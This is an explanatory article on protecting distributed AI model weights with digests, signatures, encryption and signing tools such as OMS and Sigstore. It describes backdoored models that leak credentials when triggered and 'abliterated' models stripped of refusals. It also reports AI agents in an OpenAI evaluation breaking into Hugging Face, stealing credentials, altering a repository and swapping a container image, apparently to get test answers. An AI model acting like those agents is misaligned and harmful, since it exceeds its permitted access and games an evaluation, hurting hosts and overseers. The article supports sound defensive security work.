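# Authentication and integrity checks for distributed AI model weights

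## What needs protecting when a model's weights leave their developer?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learned in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model, and anyone with both and enough hardware can run it without asking the developer. Some companies therefore keep their weights private. Customers of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send requests to an online service and never hold the model. Other developers publish their weights for everyone to download (an "open-weight" model) or deliver them under licence to selected customers. Justin Cappos, a security professor at New York University, described an open-weight model as a helper that "you just get to take home" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

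Once a model's weights leave their developer, someone can change them before they reach the customer, or someone with no right to the model can get a working copy. These risks need largely different protections. A stolen copy is usually identical to the original, so it will pass a check for altered files. An encrypted file can still come from the wrong sender, even if no outsider can read it.

### From training to the customer's server

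A language model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. When training ends, the training software writes the weights to the developer's storage, and staff then prepare them for release. They may quantise the model (store each weight at lower precision to save space), convert it to another file format, and add a configuration file and a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units the model can process. Anyone inside the company with write access can alter the files during this interval. For that reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes vouching for a model when training ends from vouching for it at publication.

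The developer next uploads the files to a model host, such as Hugging Face or NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, which stores them and serves them for download. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) counts central repositories among the high-value targets because one altered file there can reach every later downloader. Customers also don't always download from the developer's own page. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that third parties may modify, repackage or redistribute an open-weight model before an organisation receives it.

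After download, the files may stay on the customer's disk for months before a server loads them into memory. The coalition recommends checking them right after download and again just before loading, because the first check cannot detect later changes. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an empirical study of how programmers use downloaded models, found that the code that loads the models often lacks trust checks. That code also does not receive the warnings about dangerous models that appear on the host's website.

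At each of these stops, anyone with write access can alter the files, and anyone with read access can copy them. Unlike alteration, copying leaves no trace in the file. SecurityWeek noted in its coverage of weight theft that a skilled intruder can steal the weights without altering the original.

Evidence suggests that testing a model's behavior is an unreliable way to catch alterations. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When triggered, the altered model, running inside a coding tool, output project credentials. In a separate experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by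 chance. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Confirming that a file is the right one requires comparing the file itself with the original.

### Four properties

Integrity means that a file has not changed since some reference moment. Even without an attacker, a failing disk can break it by flipping one bit. Authenticity means that the file came from its claimed source. For example, a user who downloads a model from a page bearing OpenAI's name wants to know that OpenAI put it there. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the weights, and it is lost when an intruder copies an unencrypted file.

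Authorisation concerns who may use the model. A licence might permit a university but not a bank to run it, even though both could obtain the same bytes. To apply such a rule, a service first needs authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request.

A file can have any one of these properties while lacking the other three:

| Property present | Situation | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
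| Integrity | A user downloads an impostor's model exactly as the impostor uploaded it | The named company did not make it, anyone can read it, and no rights holder has permitted its use |
| Authenticity | A developer acknowledges a leaked model as its own, and someone has compressed the copy since | The numbers have changed, the public can read them, and the people running them have no licence |
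| Confidentiality | A stranger encrypts a model so that only one company can open it, and the file suffers damage on the way | The company cannot tell who sent it, the contents have changed, and the company has no licence for them |
| Authorisation | A licensed customer picks up an altered copy from an anonymous public mirror | The licence is valid, but the copy is neither intact, nor from a known source, nor secret |

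A digital signature can't identify the origin of a leaked model whose file has been changed, because any change makes the signature fail. Somebody has to establish the origin by other means, such as a public admission.

### Digests, signatures and encryption

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, the most widely used hash function for this purpose, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated digest. Computing a digest requires no key, so anyone can do it, including an attacker. A digest therefore helps only someone who already has a trustworthy record of the correct value.

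Could an attacker craft altered weights that happen to have the original's digest? Such files certainly exist, since there are vastly more possible 140-gigabyte files than there are 256-bit values. The difficulty lies in finding one. Nobody knows a method much better than trying candidates, each of which matches with a probability of one in 2^256. NIST, the US standards institute, puts the strength of SHA-256 against this attack at 256 − L(M) bits, where

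L(M) = log₂(len(M) / 512)

and len(M) is the file's length in bits. A strength of n bits means that the attack takes about 2^n steps. The deduction arises because SHA-256 works through a file in blocks of 512 bits and passes an intermediate value from each block to the next, so a long file offers an attacker more values to aim at. Even if the example model were one single file, it would have about 2.2 billion blocks, L(M) would be about 31, and 225 bits of strength would remain. That is roughly 5 × 10^67 attempts. A machine that made 10^21 attempts a second would need some 10^39 years.

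An attacker who can choose both files has an easier task. A dishonest publisher might try to create a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, then submit the harmless one for review and ship the other. NIST rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of security against such collisions, so finding one would still take the same imaginary machine about ten billion years. It rates the older SHA-1 below 80 bits, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

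Encryption makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key. Symmetric encryption uses one secret key to both encrypt and decrypt. The standard method, AES, is fast enough for very large files, but the sender and recipient must first share the key. Public-key encryption removes that need by giving the recipient a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key that is required to decrypt. It is too slow for 140 gigabytes of weights, so in practice the sender encrypts the weights with a new symmetric key, then encrypts only that small key with the recipient's public key.

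A signature is a value that the signer computes from the file's digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it is unchanged, provided they know whose key it is.

Encryption alone does not prevent tampering. Under some common methods, flipping a bit of the encrypted file flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, so an attacker can damage a model without being able to read it. Authenticated encryption detects such changes. The sender uses the secret key to compute a tag over the encrypted data, and the recipient's software recomputes the tag and refuses to decrypt if the two differ. A signature can prove to a third party which key holder produced the file, but a tag cannot, because everyone who holds the shared key can make a valid one.

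The evidence for all these strengths is that many people have tried and failed to find better attacks, but nobody has proved that none exist. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms but said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from hash functions and has versions that use SHA-256, so the findings probably don't include a practical break of SHA-256. AES also looks sound for now. Anthropic had earlier used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find a new attack on AES, but only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. The weak point is more likely to be the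 older public-key methods, which most signatures and key deliveries still depend on.

If the cryptography is broken in the future, a developer can re-sign a published model with a newer method but cannot recall an encrypted file that strangers have already saved. Adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to a National Security Agency warning reported in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

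### Five adversaries

The simplest adversary is an outsider who obtains the file, either by breaking into a company or by following a link. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues studied the break-ins in a report for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights, and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Once an outsider has a copy, only measures that make it useless, such as encryption, will help.

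A compromised model host is more dangerous in one respect, because it can alter what everyone downloads. In July 2026, an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the company's data processing to run code on one of its machines. An autonomous system of AI agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, but users without an independent record of the correct digests had to rely on the company's assurance.

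An impostor can publish malicious files by opening an account with a model host, without breaking into the host's machines. On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a real model for detecting personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository copied OpenAI's documentation almost verbatim and included a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads in a day, though HiddenLayer thought the figure was probably inflated. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository. The files had not changed after upload, so comparing downloads with the host's own digests would not have detected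 the attack.

Weights can also leak through a licensed customer. In early 2024 an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link to the files of "Miqu", a strong language model whose origin was then unknown. According to VentureBeat, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Within days outsiders were running it and, according to The Decoder, finding that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most tests. The customer was entitled to hold the weights. Passwords and encrypted downloads keep strangers out, but they don't prevent leaks once an authorised person has a readable copy.

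The last adversary is the operator of the machine running the model, such as a cloud company or a data-centre administrator. Software must normally have the weights in readable form to compute with them, and whoever controls the operating system can ordinarily read a program's memory. Encrypting the file on disk does not prevent this. When a customer runs the model on its own servers, the customer is also the operator. When the customer rents servers, the developer has to worry about a hosting company with which it may have no contract. One response is to release the decryption key only after attestation, in which the machine's hardware signs evidence of the software and settings it is running.

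### What "reconstructing" a model can mean

To say that only authorised parties can reconstruct a model is ambiguous, because people use the word for three different operations.

Developers rarely ship 140 gigabytes of weights as one file. They might divide them into thirty shards of just under five gigabytes each, with an index that lists which weights are in which shard. The loading software joins the shards automatically. Sharding makes downloads easier to manage but doesn't prevent theft, because a person who can fetch one shard can normally fetch them all. Even if some shards are missing, the weights in the others are readable, and 29 of the 30 shards contain nearly all the model's weights.

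Decryption is also a way to reconstruct a model. A recipient may have every byte of the encrypted file and lack only the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. With the key, they can recover the entire model at once, so the developer has to guard only the key instead of the much larger file.

Finally, a developer can split a model on purpose so that no single holder has enough to run it. It might keep some of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation) on its own server and deliver the rest. If only a few layers are missing, a thief who steals the others gets most of what training produced, and a capable thief may be able to train replacements. Alternatively, the developer might divide each weight mathematically into portions that look random on their own, so that a thief who steals one portion gains nothing useful.

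## What can a file check and its tamper alert tell you?

A file check starts with a reference digest, which someone computes and records at a time when they trust the file. Later, software reads the whole file again, computes a new digest and compares it with the reference. If the two differ, the software raises a tamper alert.

Comparing a file's digest with the reference digest shows, almost beyond doubt, whether the file contains the same bytes that produced the reference. You can't tell from an alert who changed the file, when, or how much.

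Most of the time a file check takes is spent reading the file. A disk that delivers two gigabytes a second needs 70 seconds to read the 140-gigabyte example model, and a recent processor can compute SHA-256 at about that speed. An older hard disk at 200 megabytes a second needs almost 12 minutes. A delay that long is tolerable once per download but awkward every time a server restarts.

Hugging Face users can check their files with the command `hf cache verify`. According to Hugging Face's official guide, *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, it compares the files on the user's disk with the checksums on the Hub, the company's model host. If everything matches, the command prints the number of files it verified. If not, it lists the mismatches and ends with a non-zero exit status, which signals failure to the script that started it. The Hub's checksum is a SHA-256 digest for weight files and usually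 an identifier based on the older SHA-1 for small text files.

By default, the command only warns about files that are missing or that the Hub does not list, but an unlisted file can change which weights are loaded. Suppose a model's repository holds its weights only in an older format, in a file called `pytorch_model.bin`, and an intruder on the user's server adds a file called `model.safetensors` beside it. The widely used Transformers library loads the newer format when both are present, so it loads the intruder's weights even though every original file still matches. Hugging Face provides two optional flags that turn these warnings into errors, and a server that loads models unattended should probably use both.

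File-integrity monitoring applies the same idea to a whole server. With AIDE, a free program for Linux, an administrator first builds a database of digests, permissions and other attributes for chosen folders. A scheduled job repeats the measurements, typically once a night, and reports any differences. The administrator has to rebuild the database after a planned update. Digesting hundreds of gigabytes of weights every night is slow, but comparing only their file sizes and modification times would miss a careful attacker who overwrites weights without changing the file's size and then sets the modification time back.

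### Where the reference digest comes from

`hf cache verify` gets its reference digests from the same company that supplied the files. The check can detect a broken download or a change on the user's own disk. But an intruder who controls the host can replace both the file and its digest, and everyone who then downloads the altered file will see a match.

If someone downloaded the model before the break-in, their intact copy won't match the host's new digest and will set off the alert. Downloading the file again, the obvious fix, installs the altered version.

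A user can avoid this by keeping the digest from an earlier download, or by getting the digest from a source the intruder doesn't control, such as the developer's website.

| Source of the reference digest | Change on the user's disk | Change on the host after the user's first download | Change on the host before the user's first download |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host, at the time of the check | Detected | Missed if the intruder also replaced the digest | Missed if the intruder also replaced the digest |
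| The user's own earlier record | Detected, if the record is out of the intruder's reach | Detected | Missed |
| A separate channel, such as the developer's website | Detected | Detected | Detected, unless the intruder controls that channel too |

The channels have to be separate in practice. If one employee's password opens both the developer's account on the host and the developer's website, an intruder with that password can change both. AIDE's database has a similar weakness. An intruder with administrator rights on the server can alter the weights and then rebuild the database, so administrators should keep a copy on another machine. With a signed manifest, covered in the next section, a developer can distribute the list of digests through the same untrusted host as the files.

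Something close to the host attack happened inside OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's report, AI agents being tested for their hacking ability exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied packages to their test environment. The agents made it fetch a container image (a bundle of software ready to run) that they had built and store it under the name of a trusted image. Any machine that then requested the trusted image by name could have received the substitute, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Container software also lets users request an image by its digest, and a machine that had requested the original by digest would have rejected the substitute.

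Meta's older download script for its Llama 2 models similarly fetched the weights and a checklist of digests from the same address, then checked the weights against the digests. That would catch an interrupted download, which was probably the purpose, but an intruder able to replace the weights at that address could presumably have replaced the checklist too.

### What MD5's weakness does and does not allow

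Another apparent flaw in Meta's script was its use of MD5, a hash function from 1991 that cryptographers have considered broken since 2004. How much this mattered depends on who the attacker is.

The break concerns collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same digest. An ordinary laptop can now find an MD5 collision in seconds. A version of the attack that needs more computation starts with two files with different contents and calculates a short run of extra bytes to add to each so that their digests match. The dishonest publisher in the previous section could use it to give the reviewer one model and customers another, both matching the reviewer's MD5 digest. The extra bytes could go, for example, in the descriptive text that many model formats allow.

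But the publisher has to prepare both files before anyone records the digest. An outsider tampering with weights that Meta has already published must match a fixed digest and can't control the original file, so collision methods don't help. The best general attack uses the length of the file, as with SHA-256, and reduces MD5's 128 bits of strength to about 97 if the example model is a single file. The imaginary machine that makes 10^21 attempts a second would then need about five years. Nobody has announced a match for a fixed MD5 digest, but the safety margin is small compared with the 10^39 years for SHA-256.

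For someone downloading Llama 2, the shared address was a bigger problem than MD5. An intruder there could have written a new checklist without attacking MD5. Still, SHA-256 takes little more computation and also stops a dishonest publisher from making two files with the same hash, so there is no good reason to choose MD5 for a new system.

### Alerts and refusals

A tamper alert leaves the altered file in place, and a server can keep using it until somebody acts. If AIDE runs at night and an administrator reads its report in the morning, a model altered just after one scan may answer customers' requests for more than a day. A gate prevents the server from loading any file that fails the check. A start-up script can act as a simple gate by running `hf cache verify` and launching the server only if the exit status is zero. If the script ignores the status, the command only produces an alert,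 which may go unread.

A gate must also check the same bytes that the server will load. If another program can write to the file between the check and the loading, an attacker can replace the file after it passes. Software can prevent this by computing the digest as it reads the file into memory and starting the model only if the digest matches the expected value. A later section covers changes to the weights once they are in memory.

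Why not put a gate everywhere? Because files change for good reasons, and the digest changes with them:

- A developer may upload a model again to correct its description or tokenizer, or to divide the same weights into different shards.
- Converting a model to another file format rearranges its bytes, even if every number stays the same.
- Quantisation changes the numbers themselves, so a quantised file can never match the original's digest.

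Digests can't show that two files hold nearly the same model. For a converted or quantised file, the user needs a new reference digest, and then has to trust whoever made the file. The user can instead check the original, convert it on their own machine and record the digest of the result. If the conversion software always gives the same output for the same input, a second person can repeat the conversion and compare digests.

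`hf cache verify` can also report mismatches merely because the developer has published an update, if the user compares an ordinary folder with the Hub's current version. Naming the exact revision in the command avoids this, although the digests for that revision still come from the Hub.

An invented example shows what harmless changes do to the value of an alert. A company runs 10,000 file checks in a year. An attacker has altered two of the files, and colleagues have changed 50 others for legitimate reasons without updating the reference digests. The check is never wrong about whether a file has changed, so it raises 52 alerts:

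share of alerts that are real = 2 / (2 + 50) = 1 / 26 ≈ 4%

The 9,948 checks that pass don't affect the share of alerts that are attacks, which would be the same if a million checks found the same 52 changes. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, staff spend 26 hours to find two attacks, and they may stop looking closely after the first twenty harmless cases. If the company used a gate instead of an alert, it would block both attacks but also keep 50 harmless models from starting.

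The remedy is to update the reference digest as part of each planned change. If staff did that for 45 of the 50 planned changes, seven alerts would remain, and two of them would be real. However, the approval step would become a new target, because anyone who can approve a new reference digest can approve an altered model. The person who changes a file should therefore not be the only one who approves its digest.

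Staff can also misjudge an alert they do investigate. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Several security systems produced signals during that attack, but nobody combined them or raised their priority in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the Italian technology company noze. None of these alerts came from a check of model files, but staff must also interpret a tamper alert correctly and act on it in time.

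### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion gave users of Hugging Face, a major model host, a practical reason to ask whether its files were still the right ones. On July 27, the company followed its first disclosure with a detailed technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test they were taking. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents spent only about the last two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems.

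OpenAI reported that in that time its agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production server, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents' write access is what matters most for integrity. On July 10, before they entered the production systems, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform. Such a credential may let its holder replace a model's files without breaking into the host, a danger covered in the later section on access. The agents also compromised an application with permission to change Hugging Face's source code and open pull requests (proposals to merge a change), noze reported. On July 13 they used a stolen key to modify a private source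 repository and open a draft pull request, which triggered an automated run of the altered code. According to OpenAI, the request was closed and the branch deleted before any of the altered code reached a release.

According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits (saved changes) or branches, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of a modified repository and a deleted branch. Dubach described the company's finding more narrowly, saying that no unauthorised change shipped through its software supply chain. That version is compatible with OpenAI's account and safer to rely on.

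Hugging Face also made stronger claims about some files than others. In its first disclosure, it described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", and by noze's account they matched their expected digests. The value of this file check depends on whether the agents could have reached the place where the company kept those digests. For public models, the company reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. The July 27 summary stated more firmly that the intrusion affected no customer-facing models, datasets or packages apart from five datasets that the agents accessed.

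The agents' behavior makes this believable. They were looking for answers to a test, and altered models would not have helped them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quoted Adrien Carreira, one of the timeline's authors, as saying that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud services carried a setting that only simulates the action. An intruder with much the same access who wanted to plant a backdoor would have had other priorities.

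An outsider who had kept a model's digest from before July 9 could download the file again and compare its digest with the old one. A match would show that the file was the same as before the attack, whatever had happened on the host in between. Someone who first downloaded the model in August had no earlier digest and needed one from the developer or an earlier user. Companies that keep their own copies of popular models could have made this comparison for many models.

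The agents stored stolen data and tools in public repositories on the Hub, so outsiders could also inspect some of what they left behind. A security firm writing in SC Media's *Dead drops in public* examined two of these repositories. From their contents and change histories, it catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510. The uploads spanned less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. These findings independently confirm part of the companies' account, but they can't rule out a change to some other repository.

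### Copying leaves the digest unchanged

A check of the original files would not have detected the theft itself. The agents downloaded private code and read datasets, and reading a file does not change its digest.

The same is true of weights, and the thief can even use the developer's published digests to check that the stolen model is complete. A gate won't stop the thief from running the model either, because the gate is part of the software that loads it, and on their own machine the thief can remove the gate or use different software.

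## How does a signature show who published a model?

Someone who checks a model's files against digests from the model host still relies on the host. A developer can remove that dependence by signing the list of digests, because an intruder on the host can't sign a replacement list without the developer's private key.

The main format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, introduced it in 2025, and Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer led the work.

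### What the developer signs

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers in an OMS signature file. The innermost is the manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its digest. For the 140-gigabyte example model, the manifest might have 40 entries, covering thirty shards of weights plus the configuration, tokenizer and index files, and take up only a few kilobytes. The signing software puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same files always produce the same list, and then signs it. The middle layer is an envelope that holds the manifest and the signature. The outer layer adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate.

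Signing produces one small file, called `model.sig` by default, that sits beside the model. It leaves the model's files unchanged, so it works with any file format. The Coalition for Secure AI considered putting the signature inside the model file but rejected this because the developers of every model format would have had to adapt. (A later section covers an encrypted format that does carry a signature in its header.) *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, also describes an optional section for other facts about the model, which the same signature would cover.

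Signing each file separately doesn't show that the files belong together. Suppose a developer releases two versions of a model this way. An intruder could combine the new weights with the old tokenizer. Every signature would be valid, but the tokenizer would feed the model the wrong numbers and the output could be nonsense. Separate signatures also can't reveal that a file is missing. In Red Hat's demonstration, the author signed IBM's Granite 3.2 2B model as a whole, deleted its configuration file and ran the check again. The check failed with a signature mismatch.

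Signing the whole model as a single block would also prevent mixing, but a user who needed only a few files would have to download and read all of them. With a manifest, users can check just the files they need. If the developer corrects the configuration file, the model needs a new signature, but the digests of the unchanged weights stay the same.

A manifest can also speed up the check. SHA-256 processes a file in order, so several processor cores can't split the work on one file, but they can hash different files at once. If the storage delivers ten gigabytes a second and each core hashes two, five cores finish the example model in 14 seconds instead of 70. On a disk that delivers only two gigabytes a second, extra cores save no time. For a single very large file, the manifest can list a digest for each portion. The verifier must then divide the file at the same places, because the digests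 of the portions are unrelated to the digest of the whole file.

### Checking a signed model

The verifier's software works in this order:

1. It checks that the key or certificate in the signature file belongs to the publisher the user expects.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest.
3. It computes the digests of the files on the user's disk.
4. It compares them with the manifest and reports failure if anything differs.

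The software checks the signature first because an attacker could have written an unsigned manifest. This order also saves time, since the software can detect a bad signature in a fraction of a second, before reading 140 gigabytes of weights.

According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the standard OMS tool, the software builds a second manifest from the files on disk and compares it with the first. An extra file, such as the intruder's `model.safetensors` in the previous section, should therefore also make the check fail. A user who checks only some of the files loses this protection, unless the loading software opens only those files.

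### Whose key is it?

A signature helps only a user who can connect the key to a person or company, and OMS supports several ways to do so.

The simplest method is to sign with a plain key pair. The developer publishes the public key, and the user gets it from somewhere an intruder doesn't control. A digest also has to come from a trustworthy source, but one key covers all of the developer's future releases. The developer has to protect the private key for as long as it is in use. The OMS tool can use a key held in a separate hardware device, which signs on request without revealing the key to the computer.

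With certificates, the user doesn't need each developer's key in advance. A certificate authority checks who the developer is and signs a certificate that links the developer's name to the public key. Another authority may have certified the first one, and so on up to a root certificate that the user already trusts. However, any authority in such a chain can certify a false key. In October 2026 a researcher showed that eight intermediate certificates of the Indian authority eMudhra had private keys so weak that anyone could work them out from public information. According to the security company Kudelski Security, eMudhra revoked all eight the day after the researcher reported them. Many programs never check for revocations, so they may have continued to accept certificates signed with those keys.

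Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. The developer signs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The software creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The software signs the manifest, records the event in a public log that accepts new entries but no deletions, and discards the private key. A user can still verify the model years later, because the log entry shows that the developer signed it while the certificate was valid.

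The log also helps companies detect misuse by dishonest employees. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of an insider who releases a model as if the company had signed it. The log doesn't prevent this, but a company that monitors the log can discover it by looking for unexpected entries under its own identity. A company that doesn't want its signing activity to be public can run a private copy of the service.

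| Method | What the user needs beforehand | What an attacker must obtain | How misuse comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The developer's public key | The private key | The developer has to notice and tell users |
| Certificate chain | A trusted root certificate and the developer's name | The developer's private key, or control of an authority in the chain | The authority revokes the certificate, but many programs don't check |
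| Sigstore | The signer's account name and login provider, and Sigstore's own root keys | Access to the account, or control of Sigstore's authority | An unexpected entry appears in the public log |

Sigstore works best when the identity belongs to an automated process rather than to a person. A company can configure GitHub to sign a model whenever a particular release script runs, and users then check the signature for that script's name. An employee's email address would stop being the right identity when the employee left.

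### Verifying a model from NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue using the certificate method. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* works through the check for DashCamNet, a small model that recognises objects in dashcam video.

The user first installs the OMS tool. NVIDIA recommends comparing the tool's digest with an expected value during installation, since a fake verifier could approve anything. The user then downloads the model and its signature separately, and downloads NVIDIA's public certificate as `cert.pem`. Finally, the user runs `model_signing verify certificate` with the model's folder, the signature file and `cert.pem`. NVIDIA's instructions omit the word `certificate`, but without it release 1.1.1 of the tool defaults to Sigstore verification. If everything matches, the tool prints "Verification succeeded."

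The weakest step is fetching the certificate, because it comes from the NGC service itself. An intruder who controlled that service could give a new user an altered model, a forged signature and a false certificate that matched it. Meta's Llama 2 script had the same problem because it fetched its weights and digests from the same address. Someone who saved NVIDIA's certificate before the break-in would be safe, so it makes sense to fetch the certificate once, confirm it through another channel if possible, and keep it.

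The eMudhra failure could also have affected this step. NVIDIA's instructions fetch the certificate with `curl`, a common download program. Kudelski Security warned that the version built into macOS doesn't check revocations and may still trust the affected authorities. An attacker who had worked out one of the keys and controlled the user's network connection could in principle have posed as NVIDIA's server. Kudelski Security knew of no confirmed attacks that used the keys.

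NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature can prove that NVIDIA published the files. For example, the catalogue shows its "Signed" badge on a 131-gigabyte copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, but users have to trust NVIDIA to have checked that the files match what Meta released.

### Does signing make the host harmless?

The Coalition for Secure AI describes a signature as one part of a claim that someone makes about a model. It distinguishes three kinds:

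- An integrity claim gives the model's digest. OMS signatures make this kind of claim.
- A provenance claim describes how someone produced the model, including the process and the inputs. It might identify the training data or the model from which a quantised version came.
- A property claim is about the model itself, such as its score on a benchmark.

In each case the signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. The claim may still be false, since a developer can sign an invented benchmark score. The coalition says users should decide whose claims to accept and stop trusting anyone who turns out to have lied. This works for NVIDIA, which has a reputation to lose, but works poorly for an anonymous uploader, who can open a new account.

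As the previous section explained, a quantised file never matches the original's digest. Provenance claims could help with this problem. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a signed record containing the digests of both files and the size of the rounding errors in each layer. Unusually large errors in one layer might indicate tampering. The proposal was one person's draft, and it expired in October 2026.

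The coalition says that if the developer signs the model and the user verifies it, the risk of a malicious or compromised host altering the model is "completely eliminated". This is true of alteration in the strict sense, but only under demanding conditions.

The user must know which identity to expect. The impostor who uploaded a fake OpenAI model under the name Open-OSS could have signed it, and the signature would have verified as Open-OSS. To detect the fraud, a user would have had to know how OpenAI signs its models. The OMS tool can't supply this information, and its documentation gives this as the reason verification has no sensible default settings.

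Signatures protect only users who also refuse unsigned files. Otherwise, an intruder on the host can delete the signature and alter the model, which then looks like the many models that were never signed. A sensible compromise is to require signatures from publishers who are known to use them. For example, a company that has verified one NVIDIA model from NGC should be suspicious of an unsigned one.

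Even with both precautions, a compromised host can deliver an old version. The user gives the verification command a folder, a signature and an identity, but no version number. A signed release with a dangerous flaw will therefore still pass after the developer has fixed the flaw in a newer release. To prevent this, the user needs to learn from the developer which version is current, for example from a signed announcement that includes the digest of that version's manifest.

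The argument fails if the host controls the identities. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) described an experiment at Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, in which the site signed each model automatically during upload. It used the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity, and Kaggle confirmed who was logged in. This is convenient for uploaders, but an intruder with full control of such a host could sign an altered model in any user's name. The public log would record the forgery, though most uploaders would probably never check it. A "signed" label on the host's website is even weaker evidence, because an intruder could display it without signing anything.

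### How many models have signatures?

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025 and says it was the first major model host to offer signatures. Kaggle's signing system was still a prototype in mid-2025, although OpenSSF also lists Kaggle as having adopted OMS.

Hugging Face is by far the largest of the three, but the only broad count of signatures there is old and concerns a different kind of signature. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) looked for signed commits, which are saved changes that a user has signed with a personal key, and found them in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had any such repositories.

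Checking those signatures also depended largely on the host. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so the study had to rely on the website to show which signatures were valid.

Probably only a small share of the more than two million models on Hugging Face have OMS signatures, though nobody seems to have published a count. That share could grow if NVIDIA extends its signing practice to the site. In December 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported that NVIDIA was expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

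### Bad models with good signatures

A signature can't show what happened to a model before the developer signed it. ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 building the backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct described in the first section. In the tests reported in *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the model launched its attack in all 50 that contained the trigger and behaved normally in all 50 that didn't. The experiment didn't involve signatures, but if the researchers had signed the finished model, it would have passed every check in this section.

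The model also linked to harmful instructions stored online rather than containing them. An attacker could therefore change the attack months later without altering the model's files, and the signature would stay valid.

Signatures would help a user who mistook this model for Alibaba's original. Alibaba's signature would not match the altered files, and nobody else could sign as Alibaba. But many people deliberately download edited models. ProjectDiscovery says the most popular kind is the "abliterated" model, edited so that it no longer refuses requests. Only the editor, who may be a stranger, can sign such a model.

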